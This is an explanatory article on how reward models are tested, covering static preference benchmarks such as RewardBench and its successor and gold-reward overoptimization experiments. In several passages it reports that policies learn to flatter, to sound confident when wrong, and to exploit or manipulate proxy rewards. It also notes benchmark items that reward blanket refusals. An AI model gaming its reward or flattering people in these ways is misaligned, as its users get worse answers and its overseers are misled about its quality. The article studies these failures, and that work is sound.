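# Static preference benchmarks and fixed gold rewards in evaluating reward models

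## What a reward model is and what it is tested against

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, which is higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers of language models use one when no rule can determine whether an answer is good. A program can check arithmetic, for example, but there is no similar check for whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can still compare two such letters, and a reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons can score a letter that no one has seen.

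The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, points in particular to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can infer what people want from what they choose.

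Since a reward model's scores stand in for human judgement, the obvious test is to compare the two. Collecting new judgements for every reward model is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use either a stored set of judgements or a simulation in which one large model replaces the human judges. Either way, they treat a single fixed source as correct. How much to trust the result depends on where that source came from and what has happened since.

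### From preference labels to scores

A preference label records a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. The usual format, described in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), marks one of two answers as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The judgement may come from a person, an automatic check of correctness, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers.

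Comparisons are easier to give than grades. Casper and colleagues note that raters often do not know how to put a number on an answer, and that their numbers are less consistent between raters. But a comparison does not record how much better the winner is. In an example from the same survey, a rater always values type A options at 1. The rater values type B options at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. A wins six comparisons in ten, even though B is worth more on average. Raters also disagree with one another. Three earlier studies cited in the survey found agreement rates of 63% to 77% between pairs of raters or between raters and researchers, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

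A formula for preferences therefore has to deal in probabilities. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose two draft replies to a customer's complaint score 2.3 and 1.2. The gap is 1.1, and $1/(1+e^{-1.1})$ is about 0.75, so about three in four raters (odds of 3 to 1) should prefer the first draft. If the scores were equal, half should prefer it. Each further 1.1 points multiplies the odds by about three, so a gap of 2.2 gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

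Scores of 102.3 and 101.2 would give the same 75%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A score on its own therefore means nothing, and the raw scores of two reward models cannot be compared until they are on a common scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted the scores of each of its reward models so that the answers of the untrained starting model averaged zero. The formula also implies that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C, so a reward model of this kind cannot represent a group in which most people also prefer C to A.

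To build a reward model, engineers usually take an existing language model and give it an output that produces one number. They then adjust its parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the labels:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the draft that scored 2.3, the loss is 0.29. If the rater chose the other one, the loss is 1.39, and the adjustment moves the two scores closer together and, with enough such labels, reverses their order. When raters split three to one over the same pair, the loss is smallest at a gap of 1.1, so the gap reflects the size of the majority. But each answer still gets only one score, which has to represent both groups of raters. Casper and colleagues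 class this as a fundamental limitation because the fitting treats disagreement as noise and favours the majority where groups of people want different things.

### What the scores are for

The language model whose answers the reward model scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. For each prompt, the system draws n answers from the policy, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

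Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. Developers collect human feedback on the policy's answers, fit a reward model to that feedback, and then train the policy against the reward model. During training, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers may repeat the whole process several times.

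Most developers also penalize the policy for its KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the policy they started with. To calculate this distance, they sample answers from the trained policy, compute how many times likelier each answer is under the trained policy than under the starting one, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The distance is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the trained policy produces more answers that the starting policy would rarely have given. Without such a penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsensical text, according to Casper and colleagues.

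A reward model may be good at choosing among sixteen answers in best-of-n sampling and still be a poor training target for RLHF. Best-of-n chooses among answers that the starting policy would have produced anyway, but reinforcement learning gradually moves the policy towards kinds of answer that the labels never covered, so the reward model has to extrapolate, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

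Learned reward models now share this work with other sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer practice in which an LLM judge grades an answer on a list of explicit criteria and the system combines the grades into one score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends automatic checks wherever the task allows them and leaves learned reward models the questions that no program can settle, such as whether a response is helpful. Some developers mix everything. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes general training with three signals at once:

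- fixed rules, which are precise but cover only what a rule can express
- reward models that score the finished answer, which give steady scores cheaply but which a policy can more easily exploit through superficial patterns
- language models that evaluate the answer, which are harder to exploit but less consistent

So learned reward models matter most where nobody can look up the right answer, and that is also where they are hardest to test.

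### Two ways of testing a reward model

People train a reward model because they cannot write down the true reward, so they also cannot check the finished model against it. They can instead train a policy on the model and ask raters to judge the policy's answers. Casper and colleagues list several drawbacks of this test. It is expensive and noisy, and its outcome may depend on many incidental choices in the training. It also relies on human approval, which the reward model learned from, so whatever raters overlooked in the training data they are likely to overlook again in the test.

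A static benchmark tests a reward model against stored judgements instead of fresh ones. Its makers collect prompts and answers once, decide which answer to each prompt is best, and publish the set. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it gives the labelled best answer the top score. Anyone can repeat the test, and running it requires no raters. RewardBench, the first and most widely used of these benchmarks, pairs one good answer with one bad one, so guessing gives 50%. Its successor, by Malik and colleagues, mostly sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%.

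A gold-reward simulation replaces human raters with a model. Gao and colleagues needed far more measurements than they could afford to collect from raters, so they took a large reward model and defined its scores as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, and then optimized a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model can score new answers, they could track both scores during optimization. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This is overoptimization, and a stored label set cannot show it directly because it doesn't contain the answers that a policy produces late in training.

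An evaluation's reference standard is whatever it treats as correct, such as the labels in a benchmark or the gold model in a simulation. In both designs, the standard stays fixed once it is made. This is useful because scores from different years are comparable only if the standard has not changed. But new policies produce answers that look less and less like the stored ones, and the people whose preferences the standard represents may come to prefer different answers, now that many of them have access to chatbots.

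A gold model also reflects the judgments of particular people at a particular time. Gao and colleagues used a reward model from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project as their gold model. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI selected that project's raters for their agreement with its own researchers, and reported that roughly half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old.

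### How a reference standard can fail

Some labels are wrong from the start. A hurried rater comparing two recipes for roast chicken might choose the friendlier one and miss that it leaves the chicken half raw, when ten more minutes would have led the same rater to choose the other. Casper and colleagues attribute many such mistakes to limited time, attention or care, but more time is not always enough. They cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having as long as they liked. A label can also accurately reflect one rater's taste and still be wrong about the wider public it is supposed to represent. Neither fault can appear in a gold-reward simulation, because the gold model is right by definition there, but the gold model's errors begin to matter when someone applies the simulation's findings to people.

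Other labels were right once and have gone out of date. For example, the staff of a small firm might prefer the more formal of two drafts of a customer letter in 2022, but find it stiff by 2026 and prefer the other. People's preferences depend on context and evolve over time, as Casper and colleagues observe, so a stored label can stop matching them. A reversal alone is weak evidence that this has happened, because raters are inconsistent enough that a second vote the next morning would overturn some labels. A label is out of date only if something other than random inconsistency explains the reversal.

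The third kind of failure, a model-shaped label, is harder to see. A label is model-shaped if it might well have been different without the influence of one of the models being compared. For example, a rater comparing two holiday itineraries might paste both into a chatbot and copy its verdict, even though the same chatbot wrote one of them. This is plausible, since Casper and colleagues report that knowledge workers increasingly hand their tasks to chatbots. The failure can also occur without a careless rater, when an LLM judge supplies the labels. Pan and colleagues list self-preference bias, an LLM's tendency to favour its own output, among the known defects of AI-generated feedback.

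Models can also shape the labels that honest, attentive raters give. A policy trained on human approval can learn to flatter or to sound confident when it is wrong, and raters may reward both. The policy also determines which answers raters see. Casper and colleagues explain that training makes features the reward model overrates more common in the next batch of answers, while features it underrates disappear. Raters then cannot correct the error because they don't see the alternative.

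A label can have more than one of these faults, but each needs a different fix. A more careful rater would have caught the raw chicken but would not have corrected the label on the stiff letter, which needs a new vote. A new vote may worsen the problem of labels shaped by models, because raters in 2026 have spent far more time with chatbots than raters in 2022 had.

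## How a preference benchmark is built and scored

Researchers build a preference benchmark by choosing prompts, generating answers, deciding which answer to each prompt is correct, filtering out doubtful items and setting a scoring rule. How they decide which answer is correct largely determines whether the labels can go out of date. Labels based on arithmetic will stay valid longer than labels based on taste, and most benchmarks contain both.

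### The first RewardBench

Researchers used to test reward models on data left over from earlier training projects. The raters behind that data disagreed so often that accuracy on it tops out at 60% to 70%, according to Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*. They wanted pairs in which one answer was better for a reason that anyone could check, such as a bug or a false statement. They collected 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, largely from existing tests of language models, and sorted them into four sections:

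- Chat (358 prompts) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weak model's, or an answer that an LLM judge graded highly against one that it graded poorly.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions, and rejected answers that read well but respond to a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) sets refusals against harmful answers. It also includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, for which the helpful answer is correct.
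- Reasoning (1,431) sets working code against code with a bug, and correct mathematical solutions against a model's wrong ones.

Even here, "better" has several meanings. A program can confirm that code has a bug, but in the easiest Chat pairs the chosen answer came from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, so the label mostly records which model wrote which answer. Lambert and colleagues state that people verified the pairs, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a report on a newer family of reward models, points out that they do not explain how.

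Each section's score is the reward model's accuracy, except that in Reasoning the 447 mathematics items together count as much as the 984 coding items. A fifth section, which contains the older test sets, enters the final average at half weight. The leading model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on the older sets:

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0$$

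Liu and colleagues average only the four main sections and report 90.4 for the same model. Anyone comparing published RewardBench scores should first check how each was averaged.

An average can also hide opposite faults. The reward model UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal on only 18% of dangerous prompts, but the helpful answer on 94.8% of harmless prompts with alarming wording. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the reverse problem, preferring the refusal on 93.0% of the dangerous prompts but the helpful answer on only 41.6% of the harmless ones. Lambert and colleagues could distinguish these faults only because their Safety section contains both kinds of prompt.

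RM-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, draws on the same pool of prompts but controls for style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,327 prompts, with 529 on mathematics, 228 on code, 129 on chat and 441 on safety. The rejected chat answers are GPT-4o answers with factual errors inserted. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 94.3 on RewardBench, but its accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 88.9% on the easy comparisons to 42.1% on the hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, according to figures from Liu and colleagues.

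### How RewardBench 2 settles what is correct

RewardBench took its prompts from tests that developers also run on finished language models, so a reward model could do well because its makers had already worked with the questions. For the second version, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. They used classifiers to sort the prompts by quality and topic, confirmed that none overlapped with twenty widely used tests, and cut about 3,000 candidates to 1,865. The answers came mainly from 20 language models. The pool was deliberately wide because reward models give slightly higher scores to output from the model they were built from.

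The method for telling correct answers from wrong ones differs from subset to subset:

| Subset | Prompts | Where the wrong answers came from | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' own errors, and errors that models inserted on request | Two LLM judges that agreed, with spot checks |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Models' own failures | Checking code, then a manual check |
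| Math | 183 | Models' own errors | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Weak, permissive or manipulated models | An LLM judge with written rubrics, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | The method of construction, which the authors checked without checking every item |
| Ties | 102 | Deliberately wrong answers | The authors, with help from AI models |

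For Factuality, GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the benchmark excludes the roughly 30% of items on which the two judges disagreed. Some rejected answers contain errors that a model inserted on request, such as a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in cricket. Reward models caught these errors more easily than the mistakes that models make unprompted. The two judges could also agree on a false answer, in which case a reward model that preferred the accurate one would lose the point.

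For the Math labels, several models answered each question five times, and the most common result became the provisional solution. A small language model then graded the other answers against it. The grader often made mistakes when answers differed in rounding, units or wording, so people reviewed every item afterwards.

For Focus, a language model altered each prompt slightly, and the rejected answers were written to fit the altered version, so no judge was needed. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected answers may be good essays, but they instead discuss the bomb's environmental effects, its influence on post-war diplomacy and the shift in American public opinion.

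### Which verdicts could change with people's preferences

One of the Math items asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer is an acute scalene triangle, whatever people prefer, and the three rejected answers all call it obtuse. Factuality labels can become outdated, because the rules of cricket may change, but they could be corrected from a rule book without a new vote. The Focus labels would become wrong only if people stopped wanting answers to the questions they had asked. The Ties labels are about as unlikely to change, though they do rely on conventions such as counting indigo as a colour of the rainbow.

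In Precise Instruction Following, each prompt carries an extra demand, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a program checks whether the answer complies. The result of that check will never change, but it is a matter of preference whether a dull answer with the emojis is better than an excellent one without them. Malik and colleagues concede that they cannot say in advance whether compliance or quality matters more. They therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that their quality would be similar. They also removed demands that tend to ruin an answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

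Judgement calls are unavoidable in Safety, which Malik and colleagues call a "constantly-evolving" task. They left out four categories of request on which views about a model's proper behaviour were still shifting: subjective matters, underspecified questions, requests that treat the model as human, and requests that involve things it cannot process, such as some images or sounds. Some of the remaining items are still open to disagreement. In one, a user wants a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct answer is a refusal that warns of infection and scarring. A sensible person might prefer instructions with a section on sterilizing needles, and more people might come to agree. The written rubrics kept the LLM judge consistent, and the manual check could catch its errors, but neither can show whether the rubrics still match what people want.

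The subset also favours refusals. In each item, the correct answer declines the request and the three wrong answers comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get full marks. The subset would therefore miss the fault that RewardBench exposed in Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. If opinion moved towards fewer refusals, the outdated labels would all err towards refusal and favour the most cautious reward models.

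The damage to the overall score would be limited, because Safety makes up one sixth of it. If opinion reversed on 45 of the 450 Safety items, a reward model that followed the new opinion would score ten points lower on Safety, and about 1.7 points lower overall, than one that kept to the old labels. That would still be enough to change the order near the top of the leaderboard.

### Correctness or preference

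Malik and colleagues decided against asking people which answers they liked, because such preferences are subjective and a benchmark built on them would lean towards the groups that supplied them. They also wanted to measure skills that matter to the finished language model. Frick, Li and colleagues do use votes. Their benchmark PPE, presented in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, contains 16,038 pairs with votes from users of the website Chatbot Arena, and a separate set of 2,555 prompts whose answers can be checked for correctness.

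PPE makes it possible to check whether a score for correctness predicts agreement with people. Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models that they had trained themselves and found a correlation of 0.89 between the RewardBench 2 scores and the PPE vote scores. But they had deliberately trained three of the models on labels with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, and two of those three scored far below the rest on both tests. For the other 14 models, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.46.

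The correlation is even weaker, at 0.03, among the leading open models in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, as Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. One of those models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2 but 52.3 on the votes, where random guessing would score 50.

Some of the mismatch may come from the votes, since voters can reward style or confidence over substance. Even so, most of the labels are safe from changing preferences only because they record correctness instead of preference. A developer who wants a reward model to recognize a tactful condolence letter learns little from testing it on geometry problems.

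### Scoring, and what models score

On the five subsets with one correct answer among four, the score is accuracy. The final score is the average of the six subset scores, regardless of subset size, so one item in Precise Instruction Following counts about three times as much as one in Focus.

The Ties subset needs a different scoring rule because its questions have several correct answers. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it should give the correct answers similar scores. The subset's score is a weighted combination of these two tests.

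For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which has more answers in the real item than shown here, a reward model might give red 4.0, green 3.6, violet 3.1, brown 1.9 and pink 0.5. Every correct colour scores higher than every wrong one, so the model passes on accuracy. It also passes on margin, because the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score (1.2) is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores (0.9).

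If red scored 6.0 and nothing else changed, the ranking would still be right, but the correct answers would span 2.9 points and the model would fail the margin test. A policy trained on these scores would gain 2.4 points by switching from green to red and only 1.2 by switching from brown to violet. Training would therefore push it harder towards always answering "red" than towards answering correctly. Doubling every score would not change either verdict, so the rule also works for reward models with different scales.

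LLM judges take the same test, but they do not produce reward scores by default. Malik and colleagues asked each judge to pick the best of the four answers and to grade each answer on its own from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method gave the better result. Judges often gave several answers the same grade, and these ties earned partial credit, such as half a point for a two-way tie. Reporting the better of two attempts gives judges a slight advantage over ordinary reward models, which get only one attempt.

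In Malik and colleagues' published table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first with 84.1. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b follows with 82.1, and the best general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 79.5. These models date from 2025, and stronger language models have appeared since. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues reported 86.5 for an experimental version of the Skywork model. Later papers often report much lower scores because they aim to compare training methods rather than to get the highest score. The best result in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), for example, is 74.4.

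Small differences between such scores mean little. If each prompt is treated as an independent draw, the top score of 84.1 has a standard error of about one point, while third, fourth and fifth place are only half a point apart. A gap of that size could also arise if one reward model matched 14 safety labels and another did not.

### How a fixed benchmark wears out

A fixed test becomes less useful as people use it, even if nobody cheats. Developers keep the training data and settings that raise the score and drop the ones that don't, so after enough rounds their choices fit that particular test. When Ai2 opened its RewardBench leaderboard in March 2024, its announcement listed Starling-RM-34B first. That model scores 80.8 in the later comparison by Liu and colleagues. ArmoRM, which took the lead afterwards, scores 90.4, and the best of the new Skywork models scores 97.8. Scores that high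 leave little room to tell good reward models apart.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, so scores again have room to improve. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, drops from 95.1 to 76.5.

Part of that drop comes from the change in format from pairs to four options. A model that always gets 90.2% of the items right and picks at random on the rest would score 95.1% on pairs but 92.7% with four options. If its errors were instead independent across the three comparisons it must get right, it would score only 86% (0.951³). The format might therefore explain between two and nine of the 18.6 points. The rest has to come from harder questions or from inflated scores on the old test.

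Malik and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's first version overrates some reward models. Among the models they trained themselves, scores on the first and second versions were correlated. The correlation was weaker among other developers' models, which they took as a sign that some of those models had become tuned to the first version. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that their own models varied more in quality, from very good to deliberately bad, while the outside models that people pay attention to cluster near the top. A wide range of quality tends to raise a correlation.

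Test questions can also leak into training data by accident. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert found that some leading reward models had been trained on a data set that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts. His counts total 673 prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark, including over half of the mathematics items. A language model had generated the overlapping data, and it probably reproduced the prompts because its developers had trained it on them.

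Skywork then removed 4,957 overlapping pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Liu and colleagues report that the models it trained on the cleaned data scored slightly higher on RewardBench, with the smaller one going from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one from 93.8 to 94.3. Leaked prompts are therefore a poor explanation for those scores.

Results on other benchmarks give better evidence that RewardBench scores have become less informative. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with gains on other benchmarks. For example, QRM-Gemma-2-27B beats RM-Mistral-7B by 13.5 points on RewardBench (94.4 to 80.9) but averages about two points less over the six other benchmarks in the comparison.

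Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. The top 20 scores therefore represent far fewer than 20 independent successes. If the shared data happened to suit the benchmark, all 16 models would benefit.

The new Skywork models appear to escape this criticism, since the best of them leads on all seven benchmarks in the report. Wang found that suspicious, particularly because Skywork had not released the training data, and devised a simple test. Many questions in JudgeBench, one of the seven, end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not change which answer is right. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, but the best one lost 13.6, or 21 of the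 154 questions, which suggests that it had partly learned the template. This result covers only one part of one benchmark and does not show that the model's 86.5 on RewardBench 2 is inflated. Anyone can easily run a version of the test on any benchmark with published items.

As a precaution, Liu and colleagues removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for matches as short as five words, and checked the answers as well as the prompts. Wang objects that a paraphrased question would pass such a filter.

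Two of RewardBench 2's six subsets can hardly separate the best models any more. The model that scored 86.5 overall scored 99.2 on Focus and 97.3 on Safety, but only 67.8 on Precise Instruction Following. Researchers have also begun to use the benchmark's items for development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which presents a method for improving LLM judges, leaves out the Ties subset, uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to refine the method and tests it on the other 1,263. The paper discloses this split, which is legitimate, but the test items come from the same sources and follow the same construction rules as the 500, so a method can adapt to patterns specific to the benchmark without seeing the test questions.

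## How a gold-reward experiment is run

A preference benchmark tests a reward model on existing answers. A policy trained against the reward model learns to produce new answers that score highly, some of them only because the reward model overrates them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues designed the gold-reward simulation to measure how much true quality a policy loses in this way, and how the loss depends on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. Researchers still use their design with newer models.

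### The 2022 design, step by step

1. Choose a gold model. Gao and colleagues took the InstructGPT reward model, which has 6 billion parameters.
2. Generate pairs of answers. A policy that has already learned from human-written demonstrations answers each prompt twice.
3. Label the pairs. The gold model scores both answers, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 labels and held back 10% of them for testing.
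4. Train the proxies. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000 labels.
5. Optimize a policy against one proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. The policy gets no information from the gold model during this step.
6. Score the resulting answers with both models, at many points along the way, and plot both scores against the distance the policy has moved.

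The labels contain no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score is always labeled as preferred, even if the gap is tiny. The main experiments apply no KL penalty, so only the training algorithm limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Afterwards, Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. The starting policy's average score is zero, so a gold score of 1 means one standard deviation better than its average answer.

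One prompt in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters scores n answers, and the highest-scoring one is selected. With n = 10, this is "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it is a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scores at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With n = 30,000, it is a sentence about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The sponge is the right answer, but the experiment counts the pothole as better because it defines quality by the gold score.

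### The two laws and where they peak

Scores for a single prompt fluctuate, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plot these averages against $d$, the square root of the KL distance between the optimized policy and the starting one.

For best-of-n sampling, the distance follows from n alone. Let $v$ be the share of the policy's possible answers that the proxy scores below the chosen one. For a single random draw, $v$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is $nv^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that density:

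$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\,\log\left(n v^{n-1}\right)dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the distance is in nats. The formula assumes that answers never tie. If a policy always gives the same answer, choosing among 147 copies changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives 4 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the distance.

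Gao and colleagues found that two formulas, each with two fitted coefficients, describe the average gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. To find the best-of-n peak, set the slope to zero:

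$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$\log d^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

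With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving $\log n - (n-1)/n = 4$ gives n of about 147.

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

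Sixteen answers per prompt give 90% of the possible gain. After the peak, the gold score falls so slowly as n grows that someone who stopped at n = 1,000 could easily mistake the decline for a plateau. The score would return to zero only at $d = 4$, which takes about 24 million answers per prompt.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves an upper limit on the gain in gold score for an idealized case in which gold scores follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, no policy can gain more than $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, or about $1.41d$. At $d = 2$ the limit is 2.83, and the example proxy's peak of 1 is about a third of that.

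With the same two coefficients, the reinforcement learning law peaks at $d = e^3$, or about 20, which corresponds to 403 nats. The heights of the two peaks are not comparable, because each law has its own fitted coefficients. The position of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small error in the fit can move it a long way. If $\beta$ were 0.30 instead of 0.25, that peak would move from 403 nats to 106, and the best-of-n peak would move from n = 147 to n = 43.

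The best-of-n law also has stronger evidence than the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula held. They did not test the reinforcement learning law this way, and they chose it from several candidates after seeing the curves. That law also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right for very short distances.

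### Why the gold score falls

A gold score that merely rose more slowly than the proxy score would be disappointing but harmless. To explain why it falls, Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who divide Goodhart's law into four types:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise.
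- Extremal: a pattern that held in the training data breaks down outside it. Longer answers may have been better in every labelled pair, but a policy can go on to write answers longer than anyone wants.
- Causal: the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

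Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If gold scores and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected gold score of

$$\hat{x} \cdot \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the gold scores, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.75 points of gold score, so the gold score should keep rising. The measured gold score eventually falls, so either the noise has a different distribution from the one assumed here or another type is involved.

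Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to the extremal type and read $\beta$ as a measure of it. On this reading, larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$ because they are more accurate on unfamiliar answers. They attribute the early shortfall, the gap between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$, to the regressional type. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the fits, because several mixtures of errors could produce a curve with the same two coefficients.

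### What moves the peak

A larger proxy reaches a higher peak gold reward. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both change smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across sizes and let only $\beta$ vary. A developer can therefore fit the curves for a few small proxies and estimate the peak for a larger one.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and size made surprisingly little difference. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

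Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score the policy reached at a given KL distance, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

KL distance is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement. Plotting gold score against proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

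The effect of the amount of training data was harder to describe, and Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for it. Proxies of every size did little better than chance until they were trained on about 2,000 labels. Training a proxy on the same labels four times did not help, but training it on four times as many labels did.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and label sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 1,000 to 10,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 0.41, and increasing it to 100,000 adds another 0.36.

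Intuitively, $M$ comparisons can identify the best of at most about $M$ answers, and the best of $M$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log M}$ standard deviations above the mean. The KL distance over which a developer can usefully optimize therefore grows with $\log M$. Doubling that distance requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

For the smallest proxy, the data barely distinguish this law from a simpler one in $\log M$ (the fits explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variance). Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training policies, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for reinforcement learning.

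### Ensembles of proxies

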